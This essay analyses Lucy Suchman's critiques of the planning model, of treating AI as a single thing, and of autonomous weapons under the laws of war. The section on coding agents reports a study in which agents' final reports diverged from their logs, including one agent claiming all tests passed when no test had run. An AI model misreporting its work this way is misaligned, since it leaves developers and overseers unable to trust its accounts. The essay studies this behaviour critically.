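# Lucy Suchman's critique of AI mythologies and military autonomy

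## Who Lucy Suchman is and what her photocopier study showed

Lucy Suchman is an American anthropologist of technology, born in Ithaca, New York, in 1951. She earned her doctorate at the University of California, Berkeley, in 1984 and spent 22 years at Xerox's Palo Alto Research Center (PARC), where she became a principal scientist and managed a group that studied how people work with technology. She later moved to Lancaster University in England, where she is now professor emerita. In the early 1980s she helped found Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility, an organisation of computer scientists worried about the military's reliance on computers, and she sat on its board until 1990.

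Suchman first studied office machines and later turned to war, particularly military training simulations and automated weapons. In both areas she asked much the same question about how much of a human situation a machine can register. She has pursued it as a member of the International Committee for Robot Arms Control and in later writing on the label "AI". An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. Situational awareness is the military term for perceiving what is around you, understanding it and anticipating what comes next.

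Suchman's best-known claim is about plans, and she reached it by watching people try and fail to make photocopies. She made the claim in her 1987 book *Plans and Situated Actions*, which grew from her doctoral thesis. PARC had issued the thesis as a report in 1985.

### The planning model

In 1980s AI, a plan was a kind of program. *Plans and Situated Actions* (Suchman, 1985) describes the planning model, which treats acting as solving a problem. A person starts in one state, wants to reach another, and needs a sequence of actions that leads there, each with preconditions and effects. She forms this plan first and then acts by executing it.

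Beginning in the mid-1960s, researchers at the Stanford Research Institute had built a robot this way, called Shakey, which moved through a few rooms and pushed objects about. Its planning program, STRIPS, started with the goal, found an action that would achieve it, made that action's preconditions into new goals, and worked backwards until it reached the robot's current state. A second program, PLANEX, monitored the execution, but Suchman points out that it monitored the plan and not the robot. It assumed that the robot had carried out each step the program executed, added a margin of error for every move, and used a camera only when the accumulated error was large enough.

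Researchers then extended the model from one actor to two. If actions express plans, then understanding other people means working out which plan they are following, and a machine that could do this might help its users. Xerox customers were complaining that one of the company's copiers was too complicated, which baffled its designers. Duguid (2013), in *On rereading*, describes the company's hope that engineers could respond by designing a machine that understood the user.

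PARC built a copier help system, which Fikes (1983) presents in *The Bluebonnet Expert Help System*, a set of slides for a talk. Its makers drew on an analysis of naive users by Suchman and a colleague named Henderson. It is very probably the system Suchman later filmed. Richard Fikes, who gave the talk, had also written STRIPS with Nils Nilsson.

### Four copies of the first page

The help system ran on a computer attached to a large photocopier. It first asked the user whether the original was bound, whether to copy both sides, and how many copies to make. It used the answers to select a plan, which it presented on a screen one step at a time. The last instruction on each screen called for an action the machine could detect, such as closing a cover or pressing Start. When the sensors registered that action, the next screen appeared. The designers thus took one detected action as evidence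 that the user had understood and followed everything on the screen.

Sometimes this worked very well. The program always checked the procedure backwards from the last step and stopped at the first unmet requirement, so it could skip instructions that no longer applied. One pair of users had to repeat a job because their original was larger than standard paper. They expected the Start prompt to come up, and it did. It looked to them as if the machine had kept track of what they were doing, but the program had only detected that a cover was still closed.

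Suchman filmed people who had never used the system before. She had already spent about twenty hours taking notes on new users in real offices, but was as confused as they were, so she wanted a record she could replay. She encouraged people to work in pairs, because two people doing a job together have to tell each other what they think is going on. *Plans and Situated Actions* sets out the recordings in four columns. The first shows what the users said and did that the machine could not detect, and the second shows the few actions it could detect. The third shows what the machine displayed or did in response, and the fourth gives the designers' reason for that response. By reading across the columns, she could find the moment when the users' understanding stopped matching the program's plan.

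In one case, two users wanted four copies of an unbound document of several pages. On earlier copiers people had placed pages on the glass one at a time, but this one took the whole stack. The screen displayed an instruction to load all of it, which they apparently did not read. One of them put in a single page. The program required only that the sensors register paper in the document handler, so the screen moved on to the Start button. She pressed it, and the machine made four copies of page one.

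"So it made four of the first?" she asked, looking at the screen. Anyone who knew the copier would have caught the mistake. But her question belonged to the first column, the actions the machine could not detect, and she could take the screen's message that the copies were ready as a yes. So she replaced page one with page two, thinking she was starting the second round. The program still treated the first job as unfinished, because finishing it required an empty document handler and the handler now held page two. The screen therefore displayed an instruction to remove the original. She thought this meant page one, said she had already removed it, and expected the machine to carry on, which it could not do until the handler was empty.

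Suchman calls this a garden path, an error that goes unnoticed when it happens and is hard to trace by the time anyone suspects trouble. In a footnote, she agrees that it is easy to imagine adding a check to the program, such as a question about the number of pages. But she argues that the check would only stand in for what a listener learns from the users' talk, and that other versions of the problem would be harder to test for. This half of her analysis has aged, because machines differ in how much of a situation they can register, and an assistant that processes speech would have had the sentence that revealed the mistake. The study also covers only one copier and reports no failure rate. Suchman called it a sort of uncontrolled experimentation and wanted a description of what people do to come before any counting.

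### Plans as resources

The study's lasting claim is that plans are resources for action and do not determine it. Suchman called what her users were doing situated action, meaning action worked out in response to the circumstances at hand, with plans as one resource among others. In the 1985 text, she writes that plans "neither determine the actual course of situated action, nor adequately reconstruct it." She compares a plan to a map, which can leave out most of the terrain because the traveller will see it for herself. A plan can likewise be vague because the person using it can look around. Svein (2023), in *Planmessighet og hverdagsliv*, a University of Oslo lecture note, picks out the book's bluntest version of the claim: "it is wrong to imagine plans as controlling actions."

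The second half of the conclusion is about how people reconstruct their work afterward. Once a job has gone well, they can describe it by reciting the instructions, which leaves out everything they did that wasn't in the instructions. The plan then seems to have governed the work all along.

The copier films alone do not prove all this. The woman with the single page had a plan, to copy page by page, and she followed it so confidently that she loaded page two before any instruction appeared. A defender of the planning model could say that she and the machine each carried out a plan, and that the two plans conflicted.

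Suchman answers that defence with an exercise by the sociologist Harold Garfinkel. He asked students to write down a short conversation on the left of a page and, on the right, what the speakers had understood by it. The more precision he demanded, the longer the right-hand side grew, until the students gave up and called the task impossible. Suchman infers that people produce the shared background behind an action when asked to explain themselves, and can go on producing it indefinitely, rather than reading it from a stored list that a programmer could copy. A program that needs the relevant circumstances spelled out in advance will therefore always lack some of them.

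### The reply from symbolic AI

Vera and Simon (1993) defended symbolic AI in *Situated Action*. Both worked at Carnegie Mellon University, and Herbert Simon was one of the founders of AI. They started from the physical symbol system, which has a memory of patterns that stand for things, processes that turn perceptions into such patterns, and processes that turn patterns into movement. Such a system doesn't need a plan. It can act directly on what it perceives, or it can cycle through perceiving, thinking and acting, with or without a long-term strategy. They argued that symbolic programs already performed well at tasks that demanded quick responses to complex surroundings, and that the programs their opponents described as situated used symbols throughout. They also supported studying how people actually use machines.

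Suchman commented on Vera and Simon's drafts, but their main target was broader than her book. They contest the idea that planning and representation are irrelevant to everyday activity, which she had not claimed, since she had described plans as resources for it. In *Response to Vera and Simon's situated action*, published in the same volume of the journal, Suchman (1993) maintained that plans are resources and do not control what people do. In *Situated Action*, another reply in that volume, Clancey (1993) instead disputed their premise that structures in the brain are the same kind of thing as the symbols people write and read.

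Vera and Simon establish that a program can be both responsive and symbolic, so the copier's rigidity is evidence against its design more than against symbols in general. The remaining dispute is whether anyone can specify beforehand which features of a situation will matter. Suchman thought the list of such features was endless, while Vera and Simon pointed to programs that revise their description of the problem as they work.

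*Human-Machine Reconfigurations* (2007) reissued Suchman's copier study with five new chapters. In the first edition, she had taken the person and the machine as given and asked what each could make of the other. In the new chapters, she asks how people come to draw the line between the two, and how shared cultural ideas about humans and machines get built into equipment. Her central term is configuration, a particular arrangement of people and machines, and on her account the capacity to act belongs to the whole arrangement. The copier makes copies only together with somebody who loads it, designers who guessed what that person would want, and a company that maintains it. One can accept this and still ask what a single part contributes, since the arrangement can do more if the same copier has a better program. But on her account, a statement about a machine's abilities has to include the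 people and things it works with, and her writing on weapons depends on this idea.

### A test on coding agents

Language models pick up background knowledge from text without anyone listing it for them, and neither side in 1993 was arguing about programs of that kind. Developers now hand whole tasks to coding agents, which are programs that use these models to read files, edit them and run commands. Unlike the older planning systems, these agents write down what they intend to do and afterwards write a report of what they did.

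In September 2026 Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026), in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, used those texts to test Suchman's claim. They took 5,851 sessions recorded from developers at work and compared three records of each: the plan the agent stated, the log of its actions, and its final report. To make the three comparable they reduced every step to one of six types, among them read, write and execute. They then measured how far each log departed from its plan:

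Divergence = 1 − LCS(plan, log) / length of plan

LCS is the length of the longest common subsequence, the longest series of steps that appears in both records in the same order, with gaps allowed. If the plan is read, write, execute and the log is read, read, execute, the longest common subsequence is read, execute. That is two of the three planned steps, so divergence is 1 − 2/3, or 1/3. A divergence of 0 means that every planned step occurred in the planned order.

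In the 2,646 sessions with both a plan and a log, divergence averaged 0.36, and agents abandoned 27.7% of their stated steps. Departing from the plan did no visible harm. The odds that a developer later changed or removed the agent's code were the same however far the agent had strayed (odds ratio 1.00, 95% confidence interval 0.74 to 1.35).

That is roughly what one would expect if plans are resources, but it is weaker evidence against the symbolic school. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich contrast Suchman with that school, for which they say plans control action and deviations are exceptions. However, Vera and Simon had allowed for action without any plan, and even the planners of the 1970s replanned when something unexpected happened. The actor here is also a program. If it treats its plans as loosely as Suchman's office workers treated theirs, then machines can do situated action too, which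 fits Vera and Simon's view at least as well as hers.

The reports bear on the other half of her claim, that people reconstruct their actions afterwards to fit the plan. A typical session had 59 actions and its report contained four claims. On average, a report referred to about one action in eleven. One agent reported that all tests had passed, although its log contained searches through the test files but no test run. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich computed a "repair" index, which is the share of the report's steps that also occur, in order, in the plan, minus the share that occur, in order, in the log. A positive value means the report resembles the plan more than it resembles what happened. The index tended to rise with divergence, with a Spearman rank correlation of 0.55, where 1 is a perfect match in ranking. They conclude that the reconstruction Suchman described can now be measured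 in text.

Part of that correlation is arithmetic, a point the paper does not raise. When divergence is zero, the log contains the entire plan in order. Any series of steps that the report shares with the plan is then also in the log, so the report cannot match the plan better than it matches the log, and the repair index cannot rise above zero, whatever the agent wrote. As divergence grows, the ceiling lifts. Each planned step missing from the log can raise the report's overlap with the plan above its overlap with the log by at most one step, which gives

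Repair ≤ divergence × (length of plan / length of report)

With the median plan of six steps and the median report of four claims, the ceiling is 1.5 times the divergence, up to the index's maximum of 1. Some upward trend would therefore be likely even if agents ignored their plans when writing their reports. The study controls for the lengths of all three records, but this doesn't remove the ceiling, which depends on divergence itself.

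A ceiling is only the highest value the index can take. In the most divergent sessions, the reports were closer to the abandoned plan than to the log. The formula doesn't require this, so there may well be a real effect, but its size is unknown. One way to estimate it would be to pair each plan and log with a report from an unrelated session and see how much of the 0.55 remains.

Sorting into six types can also introduce errors. In the example of the tests that never ran, the log records command-line searches as "execute", while the scheme puts searching in general under "read". An agent that said it would search, did so, and reported it could therefore be scored as having dropped its plan and concealed the change. The language model that extracted the plans also added steps that weren't there. When the researchers checked 171 extracted steps by hand, they found 33 that the agent had never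 stated. Errors like these can inflate the 27.7%. They also tend to pull an odds ratio towards 1, so the finding that divergence does no harm is less secure than its confidence interval suggests.

The analysis of plans covered fewer than half of the sessions, because in the rest the agent stated no plan that could be matched with a log. All the sessions involved programming, and 82.9% of them came from one tool, Claude Code. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich considered two collections of other computer work for a second test but used neither, because one contained no text by the agent and they ran out of time for the other.

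## Why she objects to treating AI as a single thing

Suchman could film the copier because it was one machine in one room, and she knew what its sensors detected. In public arguments about whether AI will take jobs or win the next war, people seldom have a particular program in mind. Suchman (2023), in *The uncontroversial ‘thingness’ of AI*, asks how people who disagree about almost everything else came to agree that AI is a thing. Thingness is the unquestioned assumption that "AI" names one definite object with its own powers.

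### From label to object

Suchman's argument starts with the vagueness of the term "AI". In a passage that the Canadian blogger Stephen Downes quotes, she says "AI" can be read as a label for the currently dominant computing techniques, which find statistical correlations in large datasets by adjusting a program's parameters in response to feedback, but few people who use the term mean anything so definite. Suchman calls this a "strategic vagueness" that serves AI's promoters, because journalists, officials and members of the public who are unsure what the term means assume that somebody else knows. In a later essay, *The Criminal Imprecision of Algorithmic Warfare* (2025), she passes on a colleague's suggestion that the letters should stand for "algorithmic intensification".

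John McCarthy coined the term "artificial intelligence" in 1955, in a proposal for a summer workshop at Dartmouth College, and it was vague from the beginning. According to Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, in *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), he and his co-applicants needed a label for varied projects, including programming languages and neural networks, that would appeal to a funder and distinguish them from the rival field of cybernetics. Bender argues that the term has never referred to a coherent set of technologies. People now apply it to programs that predict the shapes of proteins, play Go, match faces or write text.

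Next, people treat the label as an object that does things. They say that "AI", which was once a heading on a grant application, advances, transforms and threatens. Suchman calls this "hardening of the categories", a pun on hardening of the arteries that she takes from the philosopher of science Helen Verran. A category begins when somebody decides, for some purpose, that certain items belong together. As people use the category, they forget the decision and take the grouping for a fact about the world.

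Suchman adds that the techniques themselves depend on the same habit of treating something contestable as a fixed thing. Many machine-learning systems need examples that people have already sorted, known as ground truth, which developers also use to measure the system's accuracy. Bender mentions programs that supposedly predict from a photograph of a face whether someone is a criminal. To build one, somebody has to label some of the photographs "criminal", a judgement that depends on the police, the courts and local law. The finished program shows the user only a score for each new face. If the program beats chance, its makers can present criminality as something visible in a face.

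The third step in Suchman's argument is that a stable figure of AI makes it easier to invest in whatever techniques go by that name. She had given an example in 2021, when she and Meredith Whittaker, then faculty director of the AI Now Institute, reviewed *The Age of AI* in *The American Prospect*. The book is by Henry Kissinger, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, and Daniel Huttenlocher, a dean at MIT. Whittaker and Suchman wrote that it presents AI "as an entity, as superhuman, and as inevitable", and noted that most of its examples came from Google or its sister companies. In March 2021, a national commission chaired by Schmidt had also recommended $40 billion of federal investment in AI. Whittaker and Suchman argued that the techniques behind the AI boom were decades old, and that what had changed since about 2010 was the computing power and web data that a few large companies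 controlled.

Their review is better at showing whom the book serves than at judging whether it is right. As an example of the book's moralising, they quote its claim that once AI outperforms people at a given task, failing to use it may come to look negligent. They should have answered that claim task by task, since anyone can check it for reading X-rays or translating contracts.

In the last step of her 2023 argument, Suchman says that when people who sell AI and people who warn against it disagree about whether it is good, onlookers conclude that AI must be a single thing. She argues that critics who don't question this assumption risk helping to reproduce the thing they criticise.

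This holds for some disputes more than others. People arguing over whether AI is dangerous take its existence for granted, but Bender and Suchman are arguing over whether it exists. People also cope with broad terms all the time. A pharmacist asked whether drugs are dangerous will ask which drug and how much, without having to give up the word "drug". The harm Suchman describes arises when nobody asks the follow-up question. *The Age of AI* is a good example, though one book can't show how common this is.

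### Guilt as a thermostat

Ten years before the commentary, Suchman had made a narrower version of the argument, about the names of individual programs. *Wishful Mnemonics and Autonomous Killing Machines* (Sharkey and Suchman, 2013) takes the term "wishful mnemonics" from the AI researcher Drew McDermott, who complained in the 1970s that his colleagues named parts of their programs after what they hoped the code would do, such as UNDERSTAND. He wrote that such a researcher "may mislead a lot of people, most prominently himself". He suggested renaming the program G0034 and seeing whether it was still easy to argue that it understood anything.

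Noel Sharkey is a British roboticist, and he and Suchman applied this to the work of another roboticist, Ronald Arkin. Arkin had argued, in research for the US Army, that robots could be more humane on the battlefield than people. He proposed giving an armed robot a kind of guilt:

IF Vguilt > Maxguilt, THEN Pl-ethical = 0

Vguilt is a number that rises each time the robot appears to have committed an ethical violation, which people have to report to it. Once Vguilt passes a fixed threshold, Maxguilt, Pl-ethical becomes zero and the robot stops firing. Sharkey and Suchman compare this to a thermostat, which cuts off the heat at a set temperature. They point out that a neutral name like "weapons disabler" would carry none of guilt's associations, and they worry that lawmakers might come to believe a robot had feelings to guide its moral reasoning.

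A cut-off of this kind might still be worth building into an armed robot. Renaming the cut-off removes a bad argument for the robot but gives no reason to reject it. McDermott's test is still fair, because a program that does what its name implies would pass.

The vocabulary has grown since then. *Strategic Polysemy in AI Discourse* (LaCroix, Mallory and Luccioni, 2026) examines words such as "hallucination", "reasoning" and "alignment", whose everyday meanings are much richer than their technical ones. It introduces the term "glosslighting" for using such a word to evoke its everyday meaning while being able to fall back on the technical one. One of its examples is the paper that popularised chain-of-thought prompting, a method in which a language model writes out intermediate steps before its answer. That paper's title says the method elicits reasoning, although the text leaves open whether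 the model is actually reasoning.

LaCroix and colleagues distinguish this from an empty signifier, a word whose meaning has become indeterminate, and refer readers to Suchman for discussion. Someone who says "AI" without meaning anything in particular needs to name a system, while someone who says "reasoning" needs to state which of two fairly clear meanings they intend. LaCroix and colleagues also don't require intent to deceive, only that the speaker could foresee how the audience would take the word. This charge is weaker than Suchman's "strategic" might suggest, and easier to support.

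### Warnings of extinction

In 2023, fear of AI as a single powerful thing became a public cause. The Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems and warned of "nonhuman minds that might eventually outnumber, outsmart, obsolete and replace us". On 30 May the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, by Richards, Agüera y Arcas, Lajoie and colleagues, links the statement to a frenzy of concern that followed the release of ChatGPT.

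Suchman addresses the subject indirectly. In the 2021 review, she and Whittaker noted that *The Age of AI* left out climate change, and said that including it would have suggested an existential threat that did not come from China. In July 2023, she was a guest on Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000, a podcast that Bender hosts with the sociologist Alex Hanna, for the episode *Henry Kissinger, Machines of War, and the Age of Military AI Hype*. There she objected to a story of evolution in which AI becomes "the figure that's out in front" and people have to keep up. She also objected to the idea of an existential arms race with China, because it turns every doubt about AI into a reason to invest more.

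The extinction statement names no system, company or use, and her argument can be extended to it by inference. If disputes about AI as a single thing confirm that it exists and has powers, then a warning like this would make AI look powerful, much as an advertisement does, and would draw attention away from the firms that build it. Garibay-Petersen, Lorimer and Menzat (2025) found something close to this in *Creating certainty where there is none*, their study of public pronouncements by influential technology commentators. The commentators credited AI with agency while obscuring the people who develop it, and suggested that it affects everyone equally. They also made assumptions about time that leave less room for democratic intervention, since there is little to vote on if AI is coming whatever anyone does.

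None of this is evidence about how likely extinction is. A warning can benefit the company that issues it and still be correct. People who take the risk seriously could also easily meet Suchman's demand by specifying the model, who runs it, what it has access to and what it could do with that access. Such a warning would be easier to check and might be more alarming.

### One small problem

If AI is partly a promise, something must sustain belief in it when the machines fall short. To find out what does, Widder, Gururaja and Suchman (2024), in *Basic Research, Lethal Effects*, studied grant solicitations, the documents in which US government agencies invite researchers to apply for money. They started with 46,175 solicitations, narrowed them to the 9,292 from the Department of Defense, and then kept the 7,187 that were PDFs, covering late 2007 to late 2023. A program that grouped near-identical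 titles helped them find series that the department reissued year after year.

They followed three of these series. The Multidisciplinary University Research Initiative (MURI) pays mainly for science and engineering, the Vannevar Bush Faculty Fellowship supports individual academics, and the Minerva Research Initiative covers social science. All three fund basic research, which the department defines as research with no specific application in mind. Yet in its 2024 call for the Bush fellowship, the department asks for "blue sky" ideas and requires that they relate to long-term national security needs. The researchers also searched calls from the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) for "AI" and read a selection of the 101 documents returned.

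They kept finding a pattern they call "one small problem". A call praises a method for what it has achieved, admits that it doesn't yet work under realistic conditions, and offers money to close the gap. A 2021 MURI call credits reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and reward, with "dramatic success" at games like chess and Go, then questions whether the method will carry over to "problems of practical interest". The success shows that the earlier money was well spent, and the doubt justifies spending more. Ten years before, a MURI call had followed the same pattern with game theory, which could model "emotionless geniuses" but had trouble with average people who have emotions.

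A small problem can persist for years. In 2010 DARPA's Mind's Eye programme sought a camera for unmanned vehicles that could recognise actions, such as a person leaving a building, and send a text message about them. The camera was also meant to work out that an object someone had carried in but not out must still be inside. In 2022 DARPA again asked for a system to recognise objects and activities, this time with a human analyst working alongside it. Widder and colleagues suggest that the analyst's return may be an admission of the earlier plan's limits.

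The tone of the calls also changed. In 2018 a MURI call described deep learning, the many-layered neural networks behind today's systems, as having "crippling fragility", and several calls of the period excluded it altogether. From about 2020 the calls presented its success as inevitable, while still listing its flaws. One call from that year cites the "success of autonomous cars on US roads", although such cars were still limited to trials in restricted areas, and also says that tiny disturbances easily defeat deep learning. Another, from 2021, predicts without citing a source that autonomous systems will carry out many cyber tasks within ten years.

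Progress with cars is evidence about military machine learning only if the two have something relevant in common, and calling both of them AI makes it seem that they do. If the car example had referred to "lane-keeping software" instead, readers would have wanted to know how it was connected to military systems.

The "one small problem" pattern is weaker evidence than it looks, because every research call describes an unsolved problem. A cancer charity praises the last decade's drugs and then describes the tumours they don't reach, and nobody concludes that oncology is making empty promises. Testing whether researchers are keeping their promises would require listing the problems in the early calls and checking how many have since been solved. Widder and colleagues did not do this, and they call their reading indicative rather than a survey of the corpus. Solicitations also record what officials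 hoped for, and Widder and colleagues say that a study of the contracts awarded would go deeper.

A rough check contradicts them in places. Driverless taxis now carry paying passengers in several American cities. By late 2026, halfway through the ten years in the 2021 forecast, AI agents were finding and exploiting software flaws. General models can describe what a person in a video is doing, which was a large part of Mind's Eye's goal. Deep learning improved a great deal after 2018, so some officials may have changed their minds in response to evidence. They had also dropped favourites before. Control theory was prominent in the MURI calls of the late 2000s, then gave way to big data and network science. Still, the writer who in 2020 cited the success of driverless cars was describing something that hadn't happened yet, and later success doesn't make it good evidence for the claim at the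 time.

### One model, many tasks

Bender says the technologies grouped under "AI" are "all separate systems" and "all purpose-built", and that only the shared name creates the illusion of something that can learn flexibly. This fairly describes a chess program or a protein predictor, but no longer the most prominent systems. By late 2026 the same general models prove theorems, write software and run as agents, without anyone building a new one for each job. A single trained model has the range that Bender attributes to the label. People who say "AI" now often mean a model of this kind, and in those cases the word refers to something real.

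McDermott's test, which replaces a suggestive name with a plain one, supports the objection because it gives different results for different systems. Arkin's guilt variable lost most of its appeal under a plain name. But if a model renamed G0034 writes a proof and a proof-checking program accepts every step, the theorem is still proved, and nobody has to say that the model "understands" it.

Suchman is less open to criticism here than Bender, because she says explicitly that she isn't denying the techniques and technologies called AI. Her definition covers general models fairly well, but it describes how people make such programs and leaves out what the programs can do. A spam filter and a model that proves theorems both extract statistical correlations from data, so the definition can't settle any question about ability.

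In an interview for AI Now Institute's *What is AI?*, she makes a different distinction, between closed worlds and open ones. She says machine learning finds patterns in a self-contained body of data, and robots have succeeded where people rebuilt the surroundings to suit them, as on an assembly line or in an Amazon warehouse, with workers doing what the robots can't. Mathematics and programming are partly closed in this sense, since a proof checker or a set of tests can often show whether an answer is right. But agents now work on the internet and on other people's computers, which nobody has closed off for them. The distinction explains where models improved first better than it predicts where they will stop improving.

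Some critics of the industry are wary of arguing that AI is less than it seems. *Deflating “Hype” Won’t Save Us* warns that calling AI a bubble or a con is "dangerously inadequate for understanding what is actually going on", at a time when the technology is already affecting people's jobs. This criticism applies to the 2021 review, where Whittaker and Suchman wrote that the near-divine AI described in Kissinger's book bore no resemblance to the large language models then in development. It applies much less to the 2023 commentary, in which Suchman asks for closer attention to where particular systems are, what they consist of, whose interests they serve and what effects they have.

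General models make that request more pressing, because one model can be used in so many places. A research note, *Attending to ‘Computational Universalism’* (2026), considers her account of thingness alongside the scholars Lee and Ribes's discussion of "computational universalism", roughly the idea that computing applies to every domain. Someone may accept that a general model is a definite thing and still doubt that it belongs in every hospital, court and army. On Suchman's account of configuration, a mathematician using the model with a proof checker and an officer using it to plan an attack belong to two different arrangements, and success in the first is weak evidence about how well the second will work.

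On the podcast, Suchman examined one particular use of AI, shown in a video from the data-analysis company Palantir that demonstrated how an officer might run a battle through a chat window. The operator in the video learns of a possible enemy armoured battalion, asks for ways to get a closer look, and sends a Reaper drone. Suchman noticed how orderly the scene was, with no bodies or chaos and an enemy recognisable by uniforms and equipment. Those conditions would matter a great deal to anyone deciding whether to buy the system, but a test of the underlying model's general ability would not have revealed them.

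## Her case that autonomous weapons cannot obey the laws of war

Suchman told diplomats that a weapon choosing its own human targets could not obey the laws of war, partly because most fighters in current wars do not wear uniforms. Seven years later, on the podcast, she discussed a Palantir video in which the enemy did wear them.

Suchman belongs to the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, which Noel Sharkey and three colleagues founded in 2009 to press for limits on armed robots. Its members are roboticists, philosophers, lawyers and other academics. In 2018 she, Lilly Irani and Peter Asaro wrote the committee's open letter supporting Google employees who objected to their company's work on Project Maven, a US military programme to automate the analysis of drone video. She made her fullest legal argument in a briefing paper from April 2016.

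### The argument to the diplomats

States had been discussing autonomous weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts arms such as landmines and blinding lasers. Suchman presented *Situational awareness and adherence to the principle of distinction* (2016) at their third meeting of experts, in Geneva. She based her argument on the principle of distinction, the rule of international humanitarian law that requires attackers to tell combatants from civilians and from people out of the fight. She confined her case to weapons that select people, or buildings and vehicles with people in them, as targets, and left out defences that react to an unambiguous signal from an incoming device.

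Suchman's argument starts with soldiers. Military discipline requires them to follow rules, but nobody can know the conditions of a battle in advance, so whoever receives an order has to judge how it applies. Suchman calls this the "strategic vagueness" of rules. She later used the same phrase to criticize the term "AI", but in an order vagueness is a strength, because it lets a general instruction work in circumstances its author never imagined. Here she is applying her earlier argument about plans and situated action to military orders.

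Suchman argued that before a machine can direct itself, its designers must specify unambiguously the conditions for each action. A lawful autonomous weapon would therefore need a specification of "civilian", which the law doesn't provide. The 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions essentially defines a civilian as someone who is not a combatant, and Suchman reads the 1949 text as leaving the rest to common sense. An infrared camera may detect that something is human, but not whether the person is a fighter. Recognising faces or gaits requires either a database of known people or a profile of suspicious behaviour, and profiles produce false matches. She concluded that nobody can encode the distinction between civilians and combatants, that autonomous weapons violate the law, and that states should prohibit them.

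Some opponents of a ban had replied that in certain places any human being is a legitimate target, so detecting a person is enough. But a soldier might enter such a place, say a closed strip between two armies guarded by an armed sentry machine, in order to surrender. The law protects him once he clearly shows that intent. The machine's designers can add a rule to hold fire when both hands are up, but the next soldier may be wounded and able to lift only one arm, and another may wave a shirt. The designers can write rules for these cases too, but someone could then raise both hands while holding a grenade. A human sentry may also misjudge the situation, but he can shout, wait, and interpret what the man does next, even if no one listed that response beforehand. A machine could also shout and wait, but on Suchman's premises its designers would have to specify what counts as an answer.

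The briefing is inconsistent about how much this proves. Its numbered summary raises "serious doubts" about whether such weapons could be lawful, the main text calls distinction unsolved at best and in her view unsolvable, and the conclusion states without qualification that it cannot be done. A permanent ban requires the claim that the problem is unsolvable, because an unsolved problem is a reason to keep the weapons out of use only until someone solves it. Her evidence is that she knew of no research result showing progress, which supports only the claim that the problem is unsolved.

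The machine's failings also do not necessarily make the weapon illegal. In a passage Suchman quotes, the legal scholar Rebecca Crootof explains that the law prohibits weapons outright if nobody can direct them at lawful targets or control their effects. Otherwise, legality depends on the particular attack. A weapon that would be unlawful in a street market might be lawful against a column of tanks in an empty desert, even with people inside the tanks.

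### The moon over Greenland

Suchman argued that even if somebody did write the specification, an army still couldn't establish that the weapon was reliable. She drew on David Parnas, a computer scientist who in 1985 resigned from an advisory panel on the Strategic Defense Initiative, Ronald Reagan's planned shield against nuclear missiles. Software is correct if it does what its specification requires. To be reliable in use, it must also cope with the conditions it meets, including those the specification failed to anticipate.

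Brian Cantwell Smith, whom she cites alongside Parnas, gives the example of an American early-warning station in Greenland that reported a large Soviet missile attack in October 1960. Its radar had picked up the rising moon, which the designers had not allowed for.

Simulations can test a system's correctness, but testing its reliability requires repeated trials in conditions close to the real ones, or experience of the system in use. Suchman held that neither is possible for complex weapons with deadly consequences. She added that this was one of the reasons the United States abandoned Reagan's missile defence shield. The shield is a weak precedent, because the programme ended in 1993, after the Soviet Union had collapsed, and missile defence continued under another name.

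Her claim about trials was too strong as well. An army can run recognition software on drone footage without connecting it to a weapon, and compare its choices with what investigators find out later. Armies also run the kind of trials she thought were ruled out. Meduza's *NYT* (2026), a Russian news site's summary of a New York Times investigation, relays Ukraine's statement that Russia has been testing autonomous drones in the city of Zaporizhzhia since May 2026. Ukraine's former defence minister says Ukrainian forces are testing such systems in Crimea. These trials are possible, but they are wrong because they are attacks that make the people living there part of the experiment.

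### Time to decide

Campaigners against autonomous weapons ask for meaningful human control, which means that a person must be involved enough to judge whether a particular attack is lawful, not merely to approve it. Suchman returned to the idea in "Il/legal War", her chapter in *The Realities of Autonomous Weapons* (Bächle and Bareis, 2025), where she sets out Sharkey's scale of control. Sharkey accepts systems in which a person selects the target, and possibly those in which a person chooses from several targets suggested by a program. He rejects any in which the program picks the target and a person only has to approve it or gets a short time to veto it.

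Her greater worry is that automation could make human control impossible, because judgement takes time. Each army that speeds up leaves its opponents less time to decide, and they then cite the lack of time as their reason to automate. She says that "human-machine teaming", the usual remedy, works only if the designers preserve the time a person needs.

Having too many targets, however, is a different problem from having too little warning. If checking a target takes ten minutes and a program proposes sixty an hour, ten people can keep up. A commander who has only two people can find more or slow the program down, and doing neither is a choice. But if a missile will land in ninety seconds, no number of people can complete a ten-minute check. Suchman set most such defensive cases aside at the start. A jammed radio link is closer to her worry, because an operator can't make decisions for a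 drone he can't reach. Jamming is a large part of why armies want drones that need no operator.

### From the operator to the voter

In *Human-Machine Autonomies* (2016), Suchman and the technology scholar Jutta Weber apply Suchman's idea of configuration to weapons. They argue that anyone asking about autonomy or responsibility should examine the whole weapon system, including the people in it, rather than a single soldier or device.

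The idea that capacities belong to arrangements fits poorly with the briefing, which mostly compares what humans can do with what machines can do. On that view, a commander who watches a stretch of road for a day and then releases a weapon over it for ten minutes has put some of her judgement into the arrangement before the weapon selects a target. Defenders of autonomous weapons make much the same argument. Suchman's best answer would be that the situation can change during those ten minutes, for example if a school bus turns the corner.

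"Il/legal War" widens the argument further. Suchman grants that the campaign for meaningful human control is vital, but says it leaves unchallenged the assumption that war itself is under rational control. The humans who matter, she writes, include "all of us in whose names warfighting is conducted". Her example is the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Katharine Gun, a translator at the British intelligence agency GCHQ, leaked an American request to spy on UN delegates before a vote on the war. The Observer published the request that March, the invasion went ahead, and prosecutors charged Gun under the Official Secrets Act. They dropped the case in 2004 after her lawyer threatened to use it to challenge the war's legality. For Suchman, meaningful control would include the power to refuse to deploy a weapon at all because the war is illegal.

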